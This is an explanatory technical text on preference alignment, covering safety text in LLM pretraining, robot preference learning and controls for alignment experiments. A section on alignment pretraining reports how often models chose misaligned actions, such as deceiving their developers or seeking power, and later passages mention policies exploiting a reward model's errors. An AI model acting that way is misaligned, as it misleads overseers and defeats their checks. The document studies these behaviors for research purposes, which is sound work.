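| Only the safest text | 43.8 |
| Plus harmful passages rewritten to explain the risks | 33.6 |
| Plus examples of refusals | 25.1 |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0 |
| Plus tags on harmful text | 8.4 |

The tags are special markers inserted at random points in harmful passages. When the model writes, a search procedure drops the half of the candidate continuations that the marker is most likely to follow.

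Adding the tags only after pretraining still let about 30% of harmful requests succeed, which Maini and colleagues take as evidence that late fixes are superficial. But the 8% figure corresponds to their full method, which also used the rewritten passages, refusals and moral lessons, so the timing of the tags may explain only part of the gap.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) introduced the same kinds of safety text after 0%, 20% or 60% of 600 billion tokens, or never, with only safe text before that point. An earlier start meant more safety text, so if only the amount mattered, starting immediately would always work best.

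With ordinary sampling, the models were safest before the math training when the safety text started at 20% or 60%. After the math training, starting at 0% or 20% worked better. The tag-based search worked best when the tags were present from the start. The base model trained only on safe text was the least safe, consistent with the earlier result.

### Text about how AI systems behave

A language model also learns from text about AI, including fiction about machines that turn on their makers. To measure the effect, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens. For some models, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice, such as whether to deceive its developers. Each test question offered one aligned and one misaligned action. This table shows how often the models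 chose the misaligned action before any further training.

| Pretraining text | Questions used to generate the documents (%) | Other questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9 | 6 |

Tice and colleagues then gave the models identical supervised training and direct preference optimization. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on stories of aligned AI.

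The comparison was unfair to preference training, though, because the safety examples used in that training mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for toxic content, while the test covered deception and power-seeking. Preference pairs about deception might have closed much of the gap.

The stories also worked when they were added only in the last 1% of pretraining. The misalignment rate after preference training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when the stories were present throughout, although the late version used only about a tenth as much synthetic text. A developer could therefore train an existing model on such text instead of starting again. Average scores on capability tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

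One result favors leaving bad examples in. After preference training, the model trained on stories of misaligned AI behaved better than the unfiltered one.

### The case for separate stages

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, by Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), offers an explanation. A language model represents a concept as a direction in its internal activations. If the training text contains few offensive passages, the direction for "offensive" may lie close to directions for unrelated concepts. If the overlap with one of them is 0.8, where 1 means identical, pushing the model one unit away from offensive language also moves it 0.8 units away from the other concept, which can damage useful abilities. In a toy model, the overlap shrank as the data included more examples of the rare concept.

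Li, Chen and colleagues then trained billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The more 4chan text they added, the more toxic the models' ordinary output became. But when the researchers adjusted the models' activations to steer them away from toxicity, models trained with some 4chan text produced less toxic output than those trained on clean text alone. Adding too much 4chan text could make the steered output more toxic again.

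Filtering can still make sense for keeping a model from learning dangerous skills, which is different from learning to recognize bad text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill and removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents. For their largest models, this had an effect like cutting the compute for learning medicine by a factor of 7,000. The filtered models could still be aligned on medical topics, so a model doesn't always need detailed knowledge of a subject to learn how it should respond.

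A more practical argument for separating the stages is that it can save compute. Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours on H100 graphics processors. If four groups of users wanted different behavior, building their preferences into pretraining would take about 80,000 hours. With separate stages, one 20,000-hour run could serve all four groups, and each group would need only its own much shorter alignment stage.

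Labeling is a further obstacle to pretraining with preferences. If a sentence averages 25 tokens and a person needs four seconds to judge it, scoring the 3.3 billion tokens that Korbak and colleagues used would take almost 150,000 hours. The method therefore needs an automatic scorer, and someone has to decide what it should reward before pretraining begins.

Developers can also combine the approaches. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual content and personal information out of the pretraining text. The developers then trained one model for capability and another for safety from the same pretrained checkpoint and distilled both into the final model.

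None of these experiments involves a robot. The closest equivalent for a robot would be to keep known failures in D and mark them during cloning, as conditional training does with bad sentences. That seems worth trying when a program can identify the failures, since it takes little extra work.

### What old behavior leaves out

Preference labels on old recordings are most informative about actions that were common in them. Alignment can make a rare action common, and most of the policy's behavior then depends on very few labels.

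If the reference policy takes an action 1% of the time and the learned preferences score it 5β above the alternatives, the tilting formula raises its probability to 60%. In a preference set of 100 comparisons between actions drawn from the reference policy, only about two would compare this action with a different one, and a lucky result in those two could entirely explain the high score. If the 100 comparisons were drawn from the new policy instead, about 48 would compare it with a different action.

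When the policy generates new answers, a reward model can score them, as in Ouyang and colleagues' work, or people can judge them. Direct preference optimization on a fixed dataset uses no new answers.

Generating new behavior is much easier for a language model than for a robot. Sun (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs*, points out that a language model's environment is completely known, because the next state is the text so far plus the new token. Training can therefore use states that the current model reaches, even if all the human labels are old. Sun argues that this reduces compounding error and explains why reinforcement learning from human feedback can beat supervised fine-tuning. The argument is plausible, but Sun doesn't test it with a controlled experiment. An old reward model may also be inaccurate on new answers, even though the environment is known.

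New samples can also correct drift without new labels. In the three-action example from the section on direct methods, samples from the policy that had moved to the third action would reveal its large KL penalty. Reinforcement learning would then steer away from that policy unless the reward model gave it enough extra reward to offset the penalty. Finding out whether the third action is good would still require a new label.

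If the fixed pairs already cover the behavior the aligned policy will choose, the gap should be small. This may be why PPO's extra training in the simulator gave it no consistent advantage over CPL on Hejna and colleagues' half-successful Meta-World data. But PPO relied on a reward model fitted to the old labels, so the comparison does not show what new labels would have added.

### BRIDGE and the value of demonstrations

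BRIDGE, an algorithm presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, combines fixed demonstrations with new preferences. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, designed it for tasks where exploring from scratch would be slow or dangerous:

1. Clone a policy from n expert demonstrations without rewards, and estimate how the environment responds to actions.
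2. Keep only the policies whose predicted trajectories are close to the clone's.
3. Run two of the remaining policies, chosen because their comparison should be informative, and ask which trajectory is better.
4. Update the estimated preferences, discard policies that can no longer be the best, and return to step 3.

Step 2 measures closeness by the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same trajectory. Its square is

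1 − Σ √(p(τ) · q(τ)),

where p and q are the probabilities of trajectory τ under the two policies. The permitted distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so more demonstrations leave fewer policies to compare.

The analysis measures regret, which here means the total score lost during learning. In each round, the loss is the best policy's score minus the average score of the two policies that were run. After T rounds, leaving out constants and some logarithms, the regret is at most about

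√T · √log(1 + T/n) + √T / √(n · γ_min).

The number γ_min is the smallest nonzero probability with which the expert reaches any state and action at a given step. If the expert sometimes passes through a very rare state, γ_min is small and the second term is large. For 100 rounds and a γ_min of 1%, the terms are:

| Demonstrations, n | First term | Second term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.5 | 31.6 | 47.1 |
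| 100 | 8.3 | 10.0 | 18.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

For a fixed number of rounds, the bound goes to zero as n grows. The proof assumes that the demonstrator is already the best policy, so cloning alone would be enough with unlimited demonstrations. In this theory, preferences correct errors caused by having too few demonstrations, but they can't make the robot better than the demonstrator.

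The omitted constants are also very large. In the 4-by-4 grid world that Macuglia and colleagues use for testing, their formula sets the limit on Hellinger distance at more than 40 after 1,000 demonstrations, at 95% confidence. Hellinger distance can't exceed 1, so the formula rules out no policies. The experiments must have used a much smaller limit, and a limit that is too small can exclude the best policy.

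With the practical limit, good demonstrations did narrow the search. The table shows the percentage of candidate policies left after step 2 when some of the expert's actions were replaced at random.

| Demonstrations | No random actions | 10% random | 20% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 40 | 58.5 | 80.4 | 95.3 |
| 80 | 28.9 | 66.3 | 92.0 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | 65.6 | 95.4 |

When 20% of the demonstrated actions were random, even 1,000 demonstrations barely narrowed the search. BRIDGE is therefore poorly suited to datasets of mixed quality, which often work well for preference learning.

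BRIDGE had lower regret than both cloning and online preference learning in two small discrete tasks and two simulated robot tasks, where a program generated the preferences from the true reward. In the robot tasks, Macuglia and colleagues created candidates by adding noise to the clone, then ran every candidate, including some deliberately poor ones, 200 times to measure its typical behavior. Doing this on a physical robot would defeat the purpose of avoiding dangerous exploration.

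### Reaching behavior the robot has never shown

PrefPI, whose guidance formula appeared in the previous section, is instead meant for cases where the user wants behavior that no recording contains. In each round, the robot makes a batch of attempts, the user picks the best ones, and guidance toward them produces the next policy.

Several rounds of collection and training can produce behavior that is too rare to appear in a single batch. Suppose, for illustration, that the heights to which a robot lifts an object are normally distributed, with an average of 10.7 cm and a standard deviation of 2 cm. A lift of at least 19.8 cm would occur about once in 370,000 attempts, so a batch of 50 would almost certainly not include one. But the highest 20 of the 50 would average about 12.6 cm. If the robot learned to imitate those and kept the same spread, the next batch would average about 1.9 cm higher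 than the first. Repeating this would bring the average above 19.8 cm after five rounds. Guidance can speed up this improvement.

Imitating only the best attempts would also reduce variety and slow later progress. Rho and colleagues therefore keep training the policy on all successful attempts from earlier rounds as well, which preserves some variety.

Besides producing the higher lifts described earlier, PrefPI cut the time a real robot arm needed to place a cube on a plate from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds over five rounds of 30 attempts. In another test, the arm learned to throw the cube about 4.5 times as far. Success rates stayed above 90% in most rounds, but in simulated tasks, pushing for the largest changes lowered success by 20% to 30%.

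PrefPI changed the robot's behavior most on two of the three tasks in a comparison that required new behavior. On the third, FDPP produced larger detours with a higher success rate, but it needed about twice as many attempts. FDPP learns a reward model and then uses reinforcement learning. Every method received fresh preferences in each round, so the comparison does not show how much those preferences contributed.

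### Learning from failures under supervision

New attempts can also help when the robot's policy is already roughly right. In *Beyond Imitation*, Giridhar, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) freeze a cloned policy and train a separate Q-function on that policy's attempts, including the failures. The robot then samples several candidate actions from the policy and executes an average weighted toward those with high Q-values.

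After five rounds of 20 attempts per task, a real two-armed robot's success rate rose from 40% to 90% at stacking cups and from 25% to 80% at a wallet-insertion task. Fine-tuning the clone only on its successful attempts reached 55% and 30%. The labels recorded success or failure instead of preferences, but the results show how much information a robot's own failures can contain. Averaging candidate actions could be risky at the obstacle from earlier sections, because the average of steering left and steering right is driving into it.

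A person can make such practice safer by watching and taking over when necessary. *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses these takeovers as labels, marking the ten steps before each one as undesirable and the person's corrections as desirable. The loss works with unpaired good and bad actions, so the robot doesn't have to return to the same state to produce a matched pair.

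Xia and colleagues also replace the reference policy with the latest policy at the start of each round, which lets the robot move further from its original behavior. If one round of alignment multiplies an action's odds by e (about 2.7), an action with a 1% probability rises to 2.7% after one round and to 17% after three rounds with a new reference each time. Mistakes in the labels can also accumulate this way, so the policy should still be compared with the original one.

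### Borrowing preferences from other tasks

*PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses new behavior but no new human labels. It assumes that people's preferences have something in common across related tasks. For example, someone who wants a robot to open a drawer without wasted movement probably wants the same when it opens a door.

The method first trains on labeled pairs from one or more source tasks. It learns a compact description of each segment, a description of how the two segments in each pair differ, and a reward model. Robots with different sensors or joints can share most of the method's networks because each task has its own input layer.

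On the new task, the policy starts training with the learned reward. The algorithm pairs up segments of the policy's new behavior and matches the differences within these pairs to the differences within the old, labeled pairs. It compares how the differences relate to each other within each set instead of looking for identical movements. Suppose two old differences are 1 unit apart and a third is 4 units from both. If three new differences have the same pattern, the algorithm matches the outlier in one set to the outlier in the other. It then copies the old labels to the new pairs, giving less weight to doubtful matches, and uses them to continue training the reward model.

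Wang and colleagues report that, in tests on robot manipulation and locomotion, PrefO2O matched or exceeded methods that used real human feedback on the new task. The main risk is that a preference may reverse between tasks. Speed is usually good when a robot sorts blocks but not when it carries a full cup, and matching patterns alone might not reveal the difference. Collecting a few human labels on the new task would be an easy way to check for this.

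### Choosing an approach

Watching 100 random clips before collecting labels is a simple way to check a dataset's coverage. If none shows the wanted behavior, that behavior probably makes up less than 3% of the data. Recording new attempts or demonstrations would then be more useful than collecting more labels on the same recordings. If good and bad attempts are both common, a fixed preference set is a sensible place to start.

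The danger of collecting new behavior can outweigh the benefit. A robot arm moving a foam block can practice freely, and 150 attempts of 20 seconds each take 50 minutes, plus time to reset the scene. A policy that chooses drug doses can't experiment on patients this freely. It is safer to keep it close to actions the dataset covers well, test new ones in a simulator, or have an expert approve each action.

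When interaction is safe but labels are expensive, a learned reward or labels from related tasks can guide most of the training, and people can judge a small sample of the newest behavior. When labels are cheap, it is better to collect some in every round than to collect them all on the first policy's behavior.

Preferences belong in pretraining only if they are unlikely to change and a reliable program can apply them to the whole dataset. Even then, a developer who already has a pretrained model should first try adding the new material near the end of pretraining. A separate alignment stage is better for preferences that differ between users.

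## Checking what the alignment stage achieved

A policy can improve after alignment without learning anything from the preferences. Alignment also brings extra training, a new loss and often a conservative offline algorithm, any of which can improve the policy. On some popular datasets, an offline algorithm can do well even when every reward is wrong.

### Good policies from wrong rewards

For *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 policies, mostly on D4RL's running robots and on Meta-World. They used the true rewards and three wrong kinds: zero at every step, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the true rewards with the sign reversed. The table shows D4RL scores for ATAC, one of the more pessimistic of the five algorithms they tested.

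| Dataset | Cloning | True rewards | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53 | 85 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
| Walker, medium | 68 | 87 | 77 | 77 | 73 |
| Walker, expert | 108 | 110 | 108 | 107 | 108 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 27 | 102 | 66 | 77 | 48 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 68 | 92 | 46 | 45 | 41 |

On the Hopper medium data, policies trained on each of the three wrong rewards beat those trained on the true rewards. The result for the negated reward is the most surprising. Hopper's true reward includes a point for every step the robot stays upright, so a policy trained on the negated reward should make the robot fall over as soon as possible. Instead, the robot stayed up for an average of 998 of 1,000 steps, compared with 457 in the recordings.

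IQL, which many preference methods use, gained less from wrong rewards, but its score on this dataset depended little on which rewards it was given. It scored 57 with true rewards, 53 with zero rewards, 59 with random ones and 63 with negated ones. A preference method built on IQL could therefore ignore every label here and still score about as well as IQL trained on the true rewards.

### Why staying near the data can be enough

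The lava grid world from the section on datasets shows the mechanism. An agent earns 1 point for reaching a key, where it can then stay forever, and loses 1 point for touching lava, which ends the recording. The pessimistic learner subtracts the count-based penalty described earlier and also assumes the lowest possible value wherever it has no data.

If every reward is zero, a route into the lava gets a very low value because it soon reaches a point with no further data. A route to the key gets a higher value because it can continue through well-recorded states for the whole episode. The learner therefore goes to the key without any information about keys or lava. A clone fails on the same data because it also copies the moves that led into the lava.

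The same reasoning explains the Hopper result. Suppose the negated reward is −1 for each upright step and γ is 0.99. Staying up forever is worth −100 and falling after ten steps is worth −9.6, so an online learner would fall. But Li and colleagues removed the falls from the data before training on wrong rewards, so falling leads outside the data. If the learner assigns −200 to anything outside the data, falling is worth −9.6 − 0.904 × 200, or about −190, and staying up is better.

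Li and colleagues call this tendency the survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximizes whatever reward it receives, subject to staying within the data over the long term. The result is good under the true reward if the data have what they call a positive bias, meaning that the policies this procedure could produce are all nearly optimal. They estimate the bias as

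best possible return / (best possible return − worst return with wrong rewards).

With D4RL scores, and 100 as the best possible, this gives a bias of about 12 for ATAC on Hopper medium and 1.7 on HalfCheetah medium-expert. HalfCheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so good and mediocre running both stay within the data, and the learner needs rewards to tell them apart. Expert data have a strong bias simply because all the recorded behavior is good.

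Meta-World can have a similar bias. Li and colleagues ended each episode when the robot succeeded, which a learner treats as staying at the goal forever. Recordings of failed attempts stopped after 500 steps. On the peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with true rewards, 88% with zero rewards and 92% with negated rewards, compared with 58% for cloning. Pessimism did not help on every task. On Drawer Open, cloning succeeded 88% of the time, while ATAC succeeded 72% of the time with true rewards and 35% with zero rewards.

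The survival instinct can also be mistaken for learned safety. In another experiment, Li and colleagues deleted every unsafe step from 16 datasets and ran ATAC unchanged on the remaining data. It stayed within the cost limit on 9 tasks, compared with 7 for the best specialized safety algorithm on each task. A safe policy is therefore weak evidence that safety labels worked, unless training on the same data without those labels produces a less safe one.

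### Limits of the finding

Wrong rewards work only when the data happen to favor the intended behavior. Training on replay data, which contain many ways of staying upright, generally required better rewards. Li and colleagues did not test policies that learn from images or algorithms that learn a simulator. Their theory also does not account for the difficulty of finding a policy that stays within the data.

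Their comparisons also changed more than just the rewards. On Hopper medium-replay, IQL's score fell from 61 with true rewards to 16 with zero rewards, but the zero-reward run also had the falls removed. That can explain the whole drop, because IQL scored only 6 with true rewards and the falls removed. HalfCheetah has no falls to remove, so its results are easier to interpret. On its medium-expert data, IQL scored 95 with true rewards and between 38 and 71 with wrong ones.

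Li and colleagues also used the true reward to choose the algorithm's settings for each dataset and each kind of reward. They ran policies and measured their true scores, which a user without correct rewards couldn't do.

The length effect shouldn't help on the Meta-World preference data from Hejna and colleagues, because all its episodes last 250 steps. But other biases are possible. In the OPRIDE experiments, training with zero rewards worked almost as well as training with learned ones on a task that involved pushing an object.

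Yang and colleagues tested FB-PbRL mainly on the DeepMind Control Suite to avoid the survival instinct in D4RL. This was a good choice because their data are exploratory, and a policy that stays close to aimless behavior rarely accomplishes a task. They also trained a version without the preference loss, and it did worse on the two tasks where they tried it, which is direct evidence that the preferences helped.

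### Controls for an alignment experiment

Li and colleagues recommend training offline algorithms on wrong rewards as a routine check. The equivalent for preferences is to train on wrong labels, either shuffled or reversed. Shuffling swaps the preferred and rejected segments in each pair with probability one half, and reversing swaps them in every pair. The segments, the loss and the amount of training stay the same, so any difference in the result comes from the labels.

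With a learned reward, these controls resemble the wrong-reward experiments. A reward model trained on shuffled labels learns roughly a constant, and one trained on reversed labels learns roughly the negative of the reward it would learn from the correct labels. Even a constant reward affects training when episodes can end early, so the learned rewards need the same normalization in every run.

The other three comparisons are with the pretrained policy alone, a policy trained by behavior cloning on only the preferred segments, and, where true rewards exist, a policy trained on those rewards.

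| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The aligned policy only matches the pretrained one | The labels contained little useful information, or alignment barely changed the policy |
| Cloning the preferred segments does as well | The labels helped by picking out good recordings, and the more complicated loss was unnecessary |
| Shuffled labels do as well | The improvement came from the data, the algorithm or the extra training |
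| Reversed labels also improve the policy | Much of the improvement does not depend on what the labels favor |
| True rewards do much better than the correct labels | Better labels or a better method could still help |
| True rewards do no better than shuffled labels | This dataset can't show whether a preference method works |

Cloning the preferred segments is a strong baseline. If half of the recorded episodes succeed and the labeler always prefers a success to a failure, 75% of the preferred episodes will be successes, because a random pair contains at least one success 75% of the time. A policy can therefore improve a lot just by imitating the preferred episodes.

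On the sparse Meta-World labels, the contrast between good and bad segments did improve success rates. The recorded episodes succeeded 44% of the time, averaged over six tasks. Shan and colleagues report that policies cloned first from all segments and then from only the preferred ones averaged 51%, while CPL averaged 68%. The 17-point gap between these two methods is better evidence for CPL than its 24-point lead over the recordings, because the recorded robots acted with added noise and a policy might beat them simply by acting without it.

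A direct method can also improve a policy when the labels are random. CPL gives the rejected segment less weight, so it partly acts as behavior cloning. With α = 1 and λ = 0.5, raising the scores of both segments from −2 to −1 lowers the loss from 1.31 to 0.97, whichever segment is labeled "preferred". Training on shuffled labels measures this effect, which could be mistaken for a benefit of the preferences if the aligned policy were compared only with the pretrained one.

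When Yang and colleagues flipped up to 20% of the preference labels, FB-PbRL's performance declined only gradually, which shows that it tolerates some labeling mistakes. But at least 80% of the labels were still correct, so the test doesn't show how well the method would do without useful labels.

True rewards are a rough ceiling, not a strict one, as the Hopper medium results show. When they clearly beat shuffled labels, a simple summary is

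(score with correct labels − score with shuffled labels) / (score with true rewards − score with shuffled labels).

If a policy scores 80 with the preference labels, 60 without them and 90 with the true rewards, the labels produced two thirds of the gain that the true rewards could. Every run should start from the same pretrained policy and get the same amount of tuning.

### What to log during alignment

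Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy scores the preferred segment higher. Like the preference loss, it can improve while the log-probabilities of both segments fall. In this invented training run, labelers prefer hooking the drawer handle to bumping the drawer front, and nobody has judged any other action.

| Checkpoint | Hook | Bump | Other actions | Log-probability of hook | Log-probability of bump | KL(π‖π_ref) |
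|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.69 | −0.80 | 0 |
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.51 | −1.61 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.78 | −1.61 | −3.91 | 1.90 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 0.9795 | −3.91 | −7.60 | 2.85 |

The probability that the policy assigns to the correct label, hook / (hook + bump), rises from 0.53 to 0.75, 0.91 and 0.98. If some pairs are harder than others, accuracy rises too. Yet by checkpoint C, the robot hooks the handle only once in 50 attempts. Separate plots of the two log-probabilities would show trouble from checkpoint B onward, but a plot of the gap between them would look excellent. Shan and colleagues saw this pattern when they removed FKPD's KL term.

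The log-probability of the rejected segments should fall. A sustained fall for the preferred segments is sometimes harmless, but it is a reason to stop and check what the policy does instead. For a diffusion policy, an engineer can log denoising errors in place of log-probabilities, using the same noise samples at every checkpoint to make the curves easier to compare.

Accuracy is useful only on pairs that the policy hasn't trained on, and choosing those pairs at random may not be enough. In Hejna and colleagues' dense set, each of 2,500 segments appears in 2,499 comparisons, so holding out a random 10% of the comparisons would leave practically every segment in the training set. Random segments from one episode can also overlap. It is better to hold out whole episodes and compare only segments from those. With 100 held-out pairs, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage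 points, so small changes between checkpoints could easily be noise.

The distance between the aligned policy and the reference policy shows how far alignment has changed the policy's actions, even when the new actions appear in no labeled pair. For two Gaussian policies with the same fixed standard deviation σ, the KL divergence is the squared distance between their mean actions divided by 2σ². For diffusion policies, an engineer can generate an action from each policy with the same starting noise and measure the distance between the two actions. Either measurement may not reflect what happens in unfamiliar states if it is taken only on recorded ones.

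### Choosing a checkpoint by running it

Many published scores depend on a choice that someone with only offline data couldn't make. Hejna and colleagues tested their policies regularly during training. When the policy receives object positions, these tests add up to 2,500 episodes per seed, as many as the offline dataset contains.

They report the peak of the averaged learning curve, which they describe as a compromise between two common practices. Mandlekar and colleagues averaged the best result from each seed, which lets the stopping point differ by seed and favors lucky results. Kostrikov and colleagues tested after a fixed amount of training, which is possible offline but can penalize supervised methods that overfit earlier.

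Picking the best of many noisy scores also inflates the result. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 60%, and each gets 25 test episodes. The standard error is about 10 percentage points, and the best of the 20 will score about 78% on average. With 200 episodes each, the best will score about 66%. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on new episodes removes this bias.

Settings that score well on a few seeds can also score much worse on new ones. In one of the wrong-reward experiments, Li and colleagues chose a setting for PSPI, another pessimistic algorithm, that averaged 101 on two tuning seeds but only 59 on ten new seeds.

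### Estimating performance from old data

Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate how well a policy would perform using only data from other policies. The most direct method, importance sampling, reweights the recorded episodes. Each episode's return is multiplied by

Π π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_b(aₜ|sₜ),

where π_b is the behavior policy and the product runs over all steps. Episodes that the new policy would produce more often count for more. The estimate is right on average if π_b is known and sometimes takes every action that π takes, but its variance can be enormous.

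Suppose the behavior policy chooses correctly half the time at each step and the new policy does so 90% of the time. Each correct choice multiplies an episode's weight by 1.8, and each wrong one by 0.2. The average squared weight is 1.64 per step, or about 141 over ten steps, so 2,500 logged episodes are about as informative as 18 from the new policy, and as less than one if episodes last 20 steps.

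Fitted Q evaluation avoids the long product by training a Q-function for the new policy. It works like Q-learning, except that it uses the policy's next action instead of the action with the highest Q-value. If the policy favors rare actions because an earlier Q-function overestimated them, a new Q-function with a similar network may overestimate them too.

A third option is to run the policy in a learned simulator, where errors in predicting the next state can accumulate. All three methods need rewards. When only preferences are available, the rewards have to come from a learned reward model, and a policy that exploits that model's errors will score well. Using a separate reward model trained on held-out labels is safer, though it can reproduce the labelers' mistakes.

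An evaluator used to choose between policies only has to rank them correctly. It can overestimate every policy by 30 points and still pick the best one. The useful measure of the evaluator's error is therefore how much worse the chosen policy is than the best candidate.

Work from 2026 still treats this as an open problem. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which trains policies to decide how long buses should wait at stops, ranks candidates by the average value their own Q-functions predict. This takes almost no extra work, but it can favor the policy whose Q-function overestimates value the most. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) instead builds a simulator from the most similar recorded transitions and compares settings by training the algorithm inside it. It is meant to choose settings for an agent that will later learn online, so it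 does not directly address which finished policy to use.

Good default settings reduce the need to choose settings. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) identifies defaults that transfer across datasets and reports that the choice of settings can change which algorithm performs best in a comparison. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that offline selection only partly protects against deploying a poor policy. Its method assumes that a few real episodes are available and divides them between testing candidate policies and improving them.

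An engineer with a robot but little time could choose the settings and training length in advance, use the logs to reject collapsed checkpoints, and save episodes on the real robot for comparing the pretrained policy with one aligned policy. With 50 attempts each, success rates of 50% and 70% would differ by about twice the standard error of the difference, which is encouraging but not conclusive.

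### A results table that fails a control

Suppose a team aligns a hopping robot using 500 human preferences, a learned reward and a pessimistic offline algorithm. Episodes end when the robot falls. The scores below are invented. Each is an average over ten seeds, with a standard error of 2 points.

| Policy | Score |
|---|---|
| Pretrained clone | 53 |
| Clone of preferred segments | 61 |
| Aligned with correct labels | 86 |
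| Trained on true rewards | 88 |
| Aligned with shuffled labels | 85 |
| Aligned with reversed labels | 82 |

Alignment looks successful in the first four rows. It raised the score by 33 points, beat cloning the preferred segments by 25, and closed 94% of the gap between the pretrained clone and the true rewards. Suppose the reward model also predicts 80% of held-out labels correctly and there is no sign of collapse in the policy's logs.

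In the last two rows, shuffled labels closed 91% of the same gap, and reversed labels raised the score by 29 points. Correct labels scored 1 point higher than shuffled ones, with a standard error of about 2.8 for the difference, so the experiment provides no evidence that correct labeling helped. The most likely explanation is the survival instinct: the longest recordings are the best ones, and a pessimistic algorithm keeps the robot upright regardless of the labels.

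The held-out accuracy may mean that the reward model learned what people like, even though the policy could score well without that information. The results also don't show that the method would fail elsewhere, because true rewards beat shuffled labels by only 3 points here, so preferences could add almost nothing.

A better test would use the same recordings but label them for a different goal, such as hopping slowly. If the recordings contain both fast and slow hopping, a policy that follows the preferences should slow down when the labels favor slow hopping.
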